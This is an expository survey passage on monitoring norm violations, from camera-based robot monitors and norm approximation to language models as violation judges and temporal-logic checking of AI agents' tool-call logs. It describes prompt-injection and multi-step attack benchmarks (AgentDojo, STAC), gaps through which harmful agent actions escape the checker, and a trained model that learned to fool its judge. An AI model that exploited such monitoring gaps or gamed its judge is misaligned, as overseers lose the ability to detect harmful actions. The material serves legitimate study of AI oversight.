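Criado and Such therefore offer an approximation that considers each robot separately and lists the actions that fit what the monitor knows about the states before and after. If a robot has only one such action, the monitor records it and adds its effects to the known facts, which may rule out options for other robots. The monitor repeats this until nothing changes. The computation required grows with the square of the number of agents times the number of possible actions, which for the same twenty robots is 20² × 6, or 2,400.

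The approximation misses conclusions that depend on how actions combine. When the camera shows Red in the storeroom, the approximation correctly infers that Red held the door. But it then considers Blue alone, and both carrying the parcel and holding the door fit the known facts. The full search catches Blue because it accounts for the job needing a carrier.

### How many violations the monitor finds

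Criado and Such tested the monitor in simulated buildings with random corridors and randomly placed cameras, where each robot picked its moves at random. They ran 100 simulations of 100 steps for each setting. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The full search was too slow for most of the large buildings, so they also used small ones with at most ten offices and five robots. The baseline monitor checks only observed actions. The table gives the percentage of violations each monitor detected and, for the approximation, lists identified and discovered violations separately.

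| Corridors with cameras | Large: baseline | Large: approximate | Small: baseline | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In small buildings with cameras in 40% of corridors, reconstruction more than doubles the number of violations found. The approximation finds more violations in total than the full search because only the approximation includes a step for discovered violations.

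The approximation improves on the baseline more when the robots have fewer options. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, it identified 98% of violations, against 51% for the baseline. When a corridor joined every pair of offices, it identified 56%, against 42%.

A second set of experiments used random worlds with several obligations and prohibitions, where actions depended on one another. When the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action, the baseline detected 32% of violations in small worlds, the approximation 45% and the full search 56%. So the approximation falls further behind the full search when actions interact, as in the parcel example. In large worlds, with up to 500 agents, the approximation detected 68% of violations and the baseline 35%.

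In these experiments, the approximation detected 44% of violations in large worlds even when it had no chance of seeing an action. This figure seems misleadingly high because the monitor still had useful information. The simulator always let it see which agents were idle, and agents were idle only when they could do nothing else, so the monitor knew which agents had acted.

Criado and Such give cost formulas and the sizes they simulated, but no measured running times. Their simulated robots behaved at random, so detection rates would probably be lower for robots that deliberately broke the norm, since these would choose corridors without cameras. The inferences also depend on the model being accurate. If a cleaner picked up Robot 3 in *e* and put it down in *a*, the monitor would report a move that never took place.

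### Changing the cameras or changing the norm

Reconstruction leaves the cameras and the norms unchanged. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) studied what a monitor can distinguish and how to combine several monitors into a better one. Two different traces may look identical to a monitor. For example, the robots' first step looks the same whether Robot 2 goes to *a* or to *e*. A monitor is sufficient for a norm if it always correctly detects a violation. The main result, as Dastani and colleagues describe it in their survey, is that deciding sufficiency falls within the complexity bounds of model checking for linear temporal logic, the standard problem of testing whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. That problem can take exponential time, but existing tools solve many practical cases. A designer with a model of the building could therefore test a camera plan before buying the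 cameras.

In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) keep the monitor and replace the norm with one the monitor can check. They define a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each state. The monitor reports a violation if every run that gives the same answers as the observed run violates the original norm, and compliance if none does. If only some do, the verdict is undefined.

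In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of ring road is 60 mph. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It detects the violation by a car at 80 but can't distinguish 60 from 70, so the verdict is undefined for both of those speeds.

To build the replacement, take any condition φ in the norm. Let φ⁻ be the broadest condition that the monitor can check and that guarantees φ. Let φ⁺ be the narrowest condition that it can check and that φ guarantees. For a norm with trigger *c* and deadline *d*:

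```
prohibition  (c, P(φ), d)   becomes   (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)
obligation   (c, O(φ), d)   becomes   (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
```

Alechina and colleagues prove that every run that violates the new norm also violates the old one. They also prove that any other replacement the monitor can check without making false accusations misses at least as many violations of the old norm.

On the ring road, a ban on driving faster than 60 becomes a ban on driving faster than 70, and an obligation to drive at 60 becomes an obligation to drive at 60 or 70. (The paper's worked example prints the wrong formula here, one that would oblige drivers to do 80.) Another example is a university that requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether the feedback is any good, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text, so a lecturer who pads out the message will pass.

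Even the best replacement norm can be useless. If a camera reads number plates but not speeds, no condition it can check guarantees that a car is speeding, so the replacement norm forbids nothing.

Criado and Such object that an institution often cannot change its norms; an online market, for example, cannot rewrite trading law. The institution could keep the limit at 60 and use 70 only as the threshold for a fine, but it should then be careful about what it records. A car at 70 complies with the replacement norm, but the verdict under the original norm is undefined. An insurer that treated the two norms as equivalent would give speeding drivers a clean record.

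### Violation and disobedience

Even a perfect camera cannot record why a robot broke a rule. Suppose two driverless taxis pass a camera at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, one to finish its trip sooner and the other because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The camera records the same violation for both. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an institution should respond to the two taxis differently, and therefore needs to know why each one was speeding.

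They define disobedience as intentional violation. A violation is unintentional if the agent did not know that there was a norm to consider. They then separate four types of disobedience according to what the agent offers in its defence and whether it wants others to know:

| Type | Example | Agent's argument | Publicity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended violation | Agent unaware of the norm | Excuse | Indifferent | Milder response, clearer information |
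| Direct disobedience | Taxi speeds to save time | No justification | Hides it | Sanction, audit of the monitoring |
| Exception | Taxi speeds in an emergency | Justification | Indifferent | Waived or reduced sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post breastfeeding images that a platform bans | Explanation of why the rule should change | Seeks it | Sanction, review of the rule |
| Trolling | Car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | None | Seeks it | Sanction, no say in reform |

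A justification gives a reason not to punish the agent. An excuse is a claim that the agent could not have obeyed. An agent that explains its civil disobedience admits that it had a choice and states its objection to the rule.

The responses differ because the same fine would have different effects. It may deter a taxi that expected to go unseen, though that case also suggests a gap in the monitoring. Fining the taxi with the sick passenger would discourage something most people want it to do. An agent that didn't know the rule needs to be told about it. The activists expect a sanction, but their case may show that the rule is bad. The troll's owner wants the fine, so another one achieves little. Slavkovik and colleagues would use such cases to review the penalties instead of the speed limit.

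#### What the institution has to find out

The institution cannot look inside the agents, so it has to rely on what they declare and on evidence that supports or contradicts it. After establishing a violation, the proposed system classifies it in this order:

1. If the agent has a valid justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, it is an exception.
2. If the agent has a valid excuse, it is an unintended violation.
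3. If the agent publicly declares a protest, gives a valid explanation and is ready to accept the sanction, it is civil disobedience.
4. If the agent publicises the violation, gives no reason, behaves provocatively (by boasting, for example) and seeks the sanction, it is trolling.
5. Anything else is direct disobedience.

Being caught on camera does not make a violation public in this sense, because the agent has to announce it.

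The last step makes direct disobedience the default. A robot that did not know the norm, but offers no excuse, is put in the same category as the taxi that sped to save time. This is harsher than the presumption of innocence that Criado and Such suggest for choosing among possible actions, and it most disadvantages simple machines that cannot give reasons.

An agent that can give reasons for its actions may lie. Under a minimal standard, an argument is valid if it is relevant, fits the recorded account and does not conflict with reliable evidence. Where there are few cameras, there is little evidence to contradict a lie. A taxi company could program its cars to report an emergency whenever they speed, and many of those claims would pass. Requiring positive evidence, such as a hospital admission, would stop this, but it would also flag a taxi that sped for a real emergency if the passenger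 recovered on the way.

Robot 2 may fit two categories. It had no lawful move, so it has a good excuse even if it knew the collision norm, and the system would classify its violation as unintended. But it may have knowingly chosen a forbidden move, which would match the definition of disobedience.

#### A waiver is not a permission

The system keeps the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. For the taxi in the emergency, the monitor records that it violated the speed limit and that the institution waived the sanction. Suspended students in the university program, by contrast, were covered by an exception in the norm itself. They never received a token, so they had nothing to violate. Slavkovik and colleagues describe an agent like the taxi as expecting that the norm does not apply to it, which presumably fits an exception better than a waiver. But recording waivers lets the institution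 count these cases. If it waives hundreds of fines for medical emergencies, it should probably write the exemption into the speed limit.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not built the system. They argue that a toy version in a narrow domain would have taught them no more than analysis did, but they could have used one to measure how often the classifier mistakes one type for another. In their design, later evidence can change a classification, and the system records the change openly. But they assume that the institution makes no mistakes and leave appeals to future work, so a taxi has no way to contest the fine if the institution rejects its genuine emergency.

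## Household stories: language models as judges of violations

The monitors described so far need rules translated into a formal notation. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take the rules in plain English. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether such a model can also judge when someone has broken them. The researchers gave three models ten household rules and a story about a family, and asked which rules the family had broken.

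### Eighty stories and ten rules

The family is Emily, Peter and their children, Ann (seven) and Alexander (five). A program generated 80 stories about them, each with between 6 and 30 events. People enter and leave rooms and move objects, and now and then a phone rings, a kettle whistles or a cat meows. He et al. interleaved the actions of different people, because an agent watching a real house would see them that way.

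In one story, Emily puts a fork in a bucket in the sunroom while Alexander is there. The phone then rings, and there is no mention of anyone answering it. Later, Emily moves a tomato to a white crate. Three of the rules are relevant: the family must keep sharp objects out of children's reach, the person closest to the phone must pick it up, and fruit and vegetables (except bananas) belong in the refrigerator.

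The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" for each rule and explain why. Each answer covers one rule and one whole story, so two unanswered calls count as a single violation. The model also doesn't have to say who broke the rule. These answers are much coarser than the university program's verdict. The rules stay in force throughout, so the test doesn't cover validity.

Three annotators from a pool of nine computer science students and recent graduates judged each story, and their majority answer counted as correct. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators could have answered "cannot be determined" but never did, so He and colleagues counted that answer as "no" when a model gave it. GPT-4 gave it in many cases, so some of its wrong "no" answers may have been abstentions, which Criado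 and Such's robot monitor would have reported separately as "unknown".

The table gives the percentage of the 80 stories in which each model agreed with the human majority.

| Rule | Type | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't enter an occupied bathroom | Ban | 100 | 98 | 44 |
| Keep fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator | Duty | 63 | 29 | 21 |
| Wait until the staircase is free | Duty | 96 | 90 | 93 |
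| Keep sharp objects away from children | Duty | 88 | 85 | 38 |
| Whoever is closest answers the phone | Duty | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| No produce containing citric acid in the house | Ban | 71 | 51 | 51 |
| Children stay out of crawl spaces | Ban | 93 | 94 | 59 |
| Don't enter the couple's bedroom without knocking | Ban | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Supervise children in the workshop | Duty | 96 | 96 | 18 |
| Don't disturb father in his study | Ban | 94 | 98 | 94 |
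| **All ten** | | **86** | **81** | **58** |

(The original table seems to number the last five rules differently from the list of norms. Its scores reproduce the published averages for each type of norm only if the citric acid rule comes tenth instead of sixth, so the rows above follow that order.)

### What an accuracy of 86% hides

GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the humans marked, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the remaining judgments. Together with its accuracy, these figures reveal how common violations were. If *p* is the share of judgments that were violations, then GPT-4's errors add up like this:

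0.51*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.14

This gives a *p* of about 0.21. A program that answered "no" every time, without reading a single story, would therefore score about 79%. With less rounded accuracies, the figures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 both put the share at 20.5%, or about 164 of the 800 judgments. The approximate counts are:

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 80 | 31 | 0 |
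| Violations missed | 84 | 133 | 164 |
| False alarms | 25 | 202 | 0 |
| Correctly cleared | 611 | 434 | 636 |

Mixtral's ten scores average 80.5%, only about one point better than always answering "no". Llama 2 did far worse. Only 13% of the violations it reported were real, a smaller share than picking judgments at random would have given. When GPT-4 reported a violation, it was right about three times out of four. That could make it useful for flagging cases, but anyone who read only the flagged cases would miss half of the violations.

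The human verdicts are also imperfect. With a kappa of 0.68 and about one violation in five judgments, two annotators would have agreed roughly 90% of the time. GPT-4's 86% is not far below that, and some of its misses may be on stories that people also disagreed about.

### Why duties may be harder to judge than bans

The three models' average accuracy was 82% for prohibitions and 68% for obligations. He and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people state prohibitions more often than obligations, so the models' training text may contain more of them.

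A different explanation is that the two kinds of violation require different evidence. As with the robot monitor, one event can prove that someone broke a ban, but to prove that nobody answered the phone, the judge has to check every event after the ring and find no answer. The prompt stated the closed-world assumption in plain English, but the models still had to detect the missing action.

Other tests suggest that language models have difficulty with this. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at finding what had been left out of a text, but improved a lot when placeholders marked the gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in checking AI-written clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions, since an omission leaves no text for a judge to cite. Negation may add to the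 problem. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had particular trouble with it, and that even the best were inconsistent about whether an obligatory act is also permitted.

The household results support this explanation only weakly. Of the five duties, only the one about the phone requires the judge to notice a missing action. A single event can violate any of the others. GPT-4 scored 96% on one of these, the rule against stepping onto an occupied staircase. Its lowest score was on the refrigerator rule, even though putting a tomato in a crate visibly breaks it. According to He and colleagues, that rule may clash with the models' background knowledge about which vegetables people refrigerate. The stories can also be confusing. In the example above, Emily puts the tomato in the crate, and it later appears in a green refrigerator although nobody has moved it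 back.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that accuracy depends on how often people broke each rule. GPT-4 leaned heavily towards answering "no". If the families in these stories neglected their duties more often than they broke bans, GPT-4 would score lower on duties even if it were equally good at judging both. The frequency of violations may also explain why three very different models scored within about a point of one another on the phone rule. They would do so if all three nearly always answered "no" and the humans found a violation in about 24 of the 80 stories. Miss rates for each type of norm would show whether GPT-4 was worse at judging duties, but the published results don't include them.

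If the difficulty is noticing missing actions, norms offer a way around it that clinical notes often don't, because a norm's trigger shows where to look. The judge could first list every time the phone rang, then write beside each ring the event that answered it, leaving a blank if there was none. A normative token already does this in a logic program.

### Newer models, pictures and call centres

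Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models that accept images as well as text. The test stories covered five everyday norms, such as not littering and offering a seat to the elderly, with six versions for each norm. In two versions a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In three a character breaks it and gets away with it, receives gentle advice or is scolded. The sixth adds a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing norms. In this version a bystander scolds the offender and also punishes others who did nothing. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories, each about 100 words long, and turned them into four-panel comic strips. The models answered eight questions about each story in both text and comic form.

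| Model | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% over text and images together, compared with 95.8% for stories about ordinary violations.

The text scores are much higher than those from 2024, but the task is much easier. Each story is about one norm, and the violation is the main event, so the model doesn't have to search 30 events for breaches of ten rules. Only two of the eight questions ask whether someone followed or broke the norm. The others ask what the norm is, whom it applies to, and who praised or punished whom. "No" is again the usual answer, and because of how the six versions are designed, always giving it would score 69% on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o might also have had an advantage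 in judging its own stories. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this for pictures by having another program draw the six littering strips, and GPT-4o still came first, but they did no such check for the text stories.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from 318 generated customer service conversations with an airline, a healthcare provider or an insurer. The conversations average 17 turns and nearly four violations. To create violations at known locations, the researchers altered some of the simulated agent's rules, then asked the judge to apply the original rules. They kept alterations that an earlier model judge had missed, so these violations are harder to spot than typical ones. Each range below covers the three industries.

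| Judge | Violations flagged | Compliant turns fully correct | Conversations fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Small model trained for the task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

A compliant turn counts as correct only if the judge also picks the rule that governs it, so the third column understates how often the judge found such turns compliant. The last column is low partly because errors accumulate. A judge with an independent 95% chance of being right on each turn would get 17 in a row right only 42% of the time.

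The newer models find far more violations than GPT-4o. The small one flagged only 26–32% of violations before it was trained, which shows that training can make up for size. Yang and colleagues also examined 256 violations that GPT-5 missed and found that it had matched the agent's behaviour to the wrong rule in 70% of them. It had overlooked evidence, such as the agent's failure to request a document, in only 13%. Missing actions are difficult to judge, but here GPT-5 more often failed at the earlier step of working out which duty applied.

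Model judges can also report violations that did not happen. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to check a flight-booking assistant against four company policies, then compared 207 of its verdicts with their own. The judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. They agreed on just under 40% of cases, whereas a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans on about 80%. For the most serious policy, that the assistant must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, none of the reported violations was real. Since one judge misses half of the violations and another reports mostly false ones, there is no standard correction for a model judge's verdicts, and an institution has to measure its own judge's accuracy on its own rules.

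### Language models against a logic checker

He and colleagues left the comparison with logic-based monitors for later work, and Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) have since made one in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. They had language models act as agents in a parcel-delivery puzzle, a cooking game and a simulated science lab, under rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". They then checked the logs for violations in two ways. In the first, a language model read the log and the rules and judged whether any rules were broken. In the second, a language model only labelled each step with simple facts, such as "package 2 delivered", and a program checked the labels against the rules in temporal logic.

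The second method did best in all three settings, and small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Some judges also received a perfect set of labels, which did not reliably help. This suggests that the judges could recognise the individual events but had trouble tracking the order and timing that the rules required.

To isolate that problem, Alamdari and colleagues generated sequences of random observations (a red oval beside a deer, for example) and asked models whether A had occurred and B had followed later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated A and B, and were close to guessing at longer gaps. The strongest models coped with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but when the rule branched into 16 alternative sequences, they too became less accurate as the gap grew. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Stating the rule more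 precisely, or adding the logical formula to the prompt, made no reliable difference.

The comparison favours the checker because the correct answers in the delivery, cooking and science tests came from the same checker with perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labelling errors. If someone had translated a rule wrongly into logic, the test would have counted the resulting wrong answers as correct. Few real policies have 16 branches, and the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The result is still convincing for long logs with many rules about order, because a program can check order exactly and there is little reason to use a model for it.

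Labelling is still a weak point. In the delivery puzzle, the models labelled only 77–79% of facts correctly, compared with 98–99% in the science lab. The checker will derive a wrong verdict from a wrong label, just as the contract monitor did from a false report.

Adding a rule checker to a model judge can increase false alarms as well as the number of violations found. *RvLLM* (2025) tested this combination on violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, counting a violation if either the model or the checker reported one. The pair therefore always finds at least as many violations as the model alone and raises at least as many false alarms. For some models, adding the checker meant that more people who had obeyed the law were accused of breaking it. *FormalJudge* (2026) also compares a hybrid of logic and language models with models alone. It takes its correct answers from another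 language model, so an error shared by that model and the judge being tested would count as a success.

### What a model judge saves and what it costs

A language model can judge violations without a programmer encoding the rules. Writing down ten household rules takes minutes, and nobody has to list which foods contain citric acid. The model can also try to judge the vague requirements that Regorous leaves to a person, such as resolving complaints fairly.

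Some of the encoding still has to be done in the prompt, though. He and colleagues had to add that the whole family starts in the living room, that nobody else is in the house, and who is married to whom. Without such statements, the models made mistakes about where people were or added characters who weren't in the story. A logic program needs the same background facts, but it uses every fact it has, whereas a model may fail to use a sentence in its prompt.

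A model judge is also less repeatable than a logic program, which always returns the same verdict for the same log and rules. The model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next. Even a consistent model can be inaccurate. The judge that Mishra and colleagues used gave the same label more than 90% of the time when they repeated the question, but it was still wrong in most cases.

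Using a language model as the judge also means losing a derivation that someone can inspect. If the university program reports that Dr Bello broke OB101, she can trace the result back to the class, the time limit and the missing arrival, and challenge any of them. The checker that Alamdari and colleagues built keeps a similar record, listing each step of the log that changed what the rule still required. A language model can also write an explanation, as the household prompt asked it to, but that explanation is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that the verdict follows from it. Ann, from the story with the fork, could check whether the explanation mentions the phone, but not whether the phone was the reason for the verdict.

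These weaknesses matter more when a verdict has consequences, such as a penalty on a simulated trading platform or a reward in training. Mishra and colleagues used their judge to help train a second model, which posed as a customer and earned rewards for drawing the booking assistant into violations. With one training method, the judge's reports of unconfirmed booking changes rose from 133 to 302 during training. A fixed check of the recorded tool calls supported none of these reports. The second model had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread, so Mishra and colleagues rescored all their results with fixed checks.

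## Recorded tool calls of AI agents: checking obligations in temporal logic

The logic checker in the parcel-delivery puzzle relied on language models to label its facts. The actions of AI agents that use software tools need much less labelling. To delete a file or pay a bill, such an agent must issue a tool call, a structured request containing a function's name and arguments. The software around the agent can record each call and its result. These records form a trace, which a program can check against rules without a language model.

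In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed other researchers' published logs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event records against formulas in temporal logic. No agent ran during the test, so the results show what the checker would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

### One formula and two logs

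In temporal logic, which can relate events at different points in a trace, the rule that every destructive action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object looks like this:

```
□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )
```

The box means "always", so the rest must hold at every event in the trace. The symbol ∀a means "for every object a", and the arrow means "if … then". The diamond means "once", which is true if the approval occurs now or occurred earlier. Suppose an agent deletes the file `budget` at step 9. The formula holds if an approval for `budget` appears at any earlier step, but an approval for the file `minutes` makes no difference.

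MonPoly searches the log for violations, which have the form `destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)`, and reports each event that matches. The destructive action triggers the norm, and the missing approval is the failure to conform. The formula doesn't specify when the rule was enacted or repealed. "Always" applies the rule to every event, so a company that introduced it on a Wednesday would have to leave earlier deletions out of the log.

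Kekatos and colleagues examine two logs from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each tool call looks harmless but the sequence causes harm. A script first sorts the calls by keywords in the tools' names and drops any that only read data.

| Chain | Relevant calls | Events the checker receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion`, `delete` | `approval(395)`, `destructive(395)` | No alarm |
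| 0 | An export, with no approval anywhere | `export(0)` | Alarm |

Both verdicts are correct for the events that MonPoly received. But every chain in STAC is an attack, so the missing alarm for number 395 is a missed attack. The script classified the third call as an approval because the tool's name contains "confirm", but nothing in the four calls shows that a person agreed to the deletion. Heathhedge, the engine repairer, could report its own repairs in the same way.

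The events also lack information the formula needs. The script drops the object, so the number in `approval(395)` identifies only the chain. If an agent obtained approval to delete one old draft and then deleted the whole customer database, the log would contain an approval followed by a destructive action, and MonPoly would report no violation.

### What five obligations flagged

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five obligations of this form, which require earlier approval for destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Besides STAC, they used AgentDojo, a test in which an assistant handles somebody's banking, team chat, travel or office work and encounters text planted to redirect it. The AgentDojo runs came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

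| Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Three other checkers, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, which is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas properly. This agreement does not show that the labels were correct, because all four checkers used the same labelled log. An early version of the script mislabelled some calls because it treated any tool name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. As a result, 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and a similar tool counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in their runs. Fixing this and a related mistake with read-only tools raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

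The AgentDojo figure is also based on a looser criterion than the STAC one. An alarm anywhere in an AgentDojo run counted as detecting the attack, even if it concerned a payment that the user had asked for, whereas in STAC the alarm had to concern the final, harmful step. In 52% of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, but this may overstate how often the alarms gave useful early warning, because some of them were probably about the user's own tasks.

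### What an alarm would be worth

AgentDojo has far more attacked runs than harmless ones, whereas a company would hope for the reverse. Suppose that one run in 100 contained a successful attack and that the checker's measured rates still held. Out of 10,000 runs, the checker would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Only about 2.4% of its alarms would be correct, so a reviewer would open about 42 flagged runs for each attack found.

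The last column below repeats this calculation for each of AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Correct alarms if 1 run in 100 were an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.8% |
| Team chat | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.0% |

Banking and travel look like opposites, but an alarm means about equally little in both. In banking, the checker catches nearly every attack because it flags nearly every run, since moving money is what the assistant is there to do. Travel tasks seldom involve payments or exports, so the checker rarely raises an alarm, and the alarms it does raise aren't much more reliable. (The harmless groups are small. For all 123 runs together, the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 38%.)

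Kekatos and colleagues agree that this is no basis for blocking an agent's actions and suggest using the alarms to select runs for human review. They also tried a more precise rule for payments. In their example, two banking runs contain the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run the money goes to a supplier that appears among the past transactions, and in the attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The last call alone can't separate the two runs, but a rule that refers to earlier events can:

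```
□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )
```

This rule reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24% compared with the general rule on payments, while detection fell only from 79% to 70%. The improvement held up in a pooled test over many models. But under the same hypothetical, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 1.8% to 2.9%.

### Approvals that nobody could give

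The formula mostly can't make its intended distinction between approved and unapproved actions on these logs, because they contain almost no approvals. A search of the tool names found none in AgentDojo's 6,899 runs and approvals in only 6 of the 483 STAC chains. Without approvals, the condition after the arrow is always false, and the rule amounts to "no destructive actions". Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

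Better record-keeping alone would not fix this. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so no one could approve an action the agent proposes later. STAC has longer conversations, but its attacks work by adding the harmful step without going back to the user. A search of the users' messages found clear permission in 39 chains, and any approval came before the harmful step in only 3 chains.

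As a comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer service test whose policies require the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 τ-bench runs, there was an explicit approval before the change. τ-bench cannot measure detection because it has no attacks. The researchers suggest that future tests combine its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

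The false alarms can also be read as a result of how the paper defines approval, an interpretation it mentions only briefly. If a user writes "pay this invoice" and the agent pays it, many people would say that the user has already approved the payment. Kekatos and colleagues define an approval as a response to a proposed action, which excludes the original request. This is a constitutive rule, like the auction's rule about raised hands, and with a different one the checker would no longer flag many of the 36 harmless runs. However, it would then also have to compare the payee and amount with what the user asked for.

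All the logs also record only the order of the calls, not when they took place. A rule that consent expires after 24 hours is easy to write in this logic, but the researchers had to test it on logs they wrote themselves. In one of these, a customer consents at hour 0 and again at hour 50. MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12, reports a violation for the same export at hour 48, and accepts it again at hour 60.

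They propose that every event in a log should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What a checker could then establish |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Whether a consent has expired |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what, and by what means |
| `object`, `recipient` | Whether an approval covers this file or this payee |
| `approval_id`, `session_id` | Which approval the agent relied on, and in which session |
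| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a fact came from, and how far to trust it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What the action changed |

The existing logs record the tool and the action, and some also record the object or the recipient. The software that runs the agent has all twelve fields available when it makes a call, so recording them should take little extra work. The last two rows of the table matter for accuracy as well as for detail, because text in a record can mislead a checker, and in these tests tying each fact to the lookup that produced it helped. No field identifies which version of a rule was in force, but an institution that keeps dates for its rules could work this out from the timestamp.

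A single tool call can make several facts true at once, for instance by opening a channel and moving a record through it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a monitor that gives each of these facts its own timestamp will lengthen every time limit without any visible error. Their system gives all the facts from one call the same timestamp.

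Checking tool calls would miss some harm even if the log were complete. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records in which the danger is often in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private details. Checks for the five obligations flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. A person or a language model still has to judge that kind of content.

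### Duties that stay open until the run ends

The rule on approvals looks backwards, so a checker can settle the matter as soon as the agent proposes a deletion. Rules about the future are harder. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for both kinds, designed for the tool calls of AI agents. One of their examples requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation:

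```
always ( search → eventually cite )
```

Suppose a rule requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. If the agent searches at step 3 and has cited nothing by step 10, it has not broken the rule, because it could still cite something at step 11. The same is true at every later step, so no unfinished run can violate the rule. A ban on the delete tool is different, because a single call breaks it, whatever happens later.

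Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable during a run if some unfinished run can already settle that the agent has broken it. Their checker tests such rules before each call and leaves the others until the end. The following examples show how much depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Earliest proof of a violation | Earliest proof of conformance |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the delete tool | First use | End of the run |
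| Get approval before each deletion | First unapproved deletion | End of the run |
| Cite something after every search | End of the run | End of the run |
| Cite something within five calls of every search | Fifth call without a citation | End of the run |
| Search at least once | End of the run | First search |

The third rule is an achievement obligation without an explicit deadline, so the end of the run serves as one. This is reasonable for an agent that answers a question and stops. But if an assistant keeps one session open for months, "eventually" lets it put off the duty almost indefinitely. The fourth rule solves this by counting calls, though most institutions would rather count hours or days, which again requires timestamps.

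### A score for following the procedure

A checker can also report how much of a procedure an agent followed. In AgentLTL, each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

In one sample task, the agent calls tool A to get a list of three numbers, processes each of them with tool B, and adds up the results with tool D. The checker applies six rules:

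| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Use A | 2 |
| Use A before D | 3 |
| Make at least three processing calls | 3 |
| Use B at least three times | 3 |
| Use B before D | 4 |
| Use D | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** |

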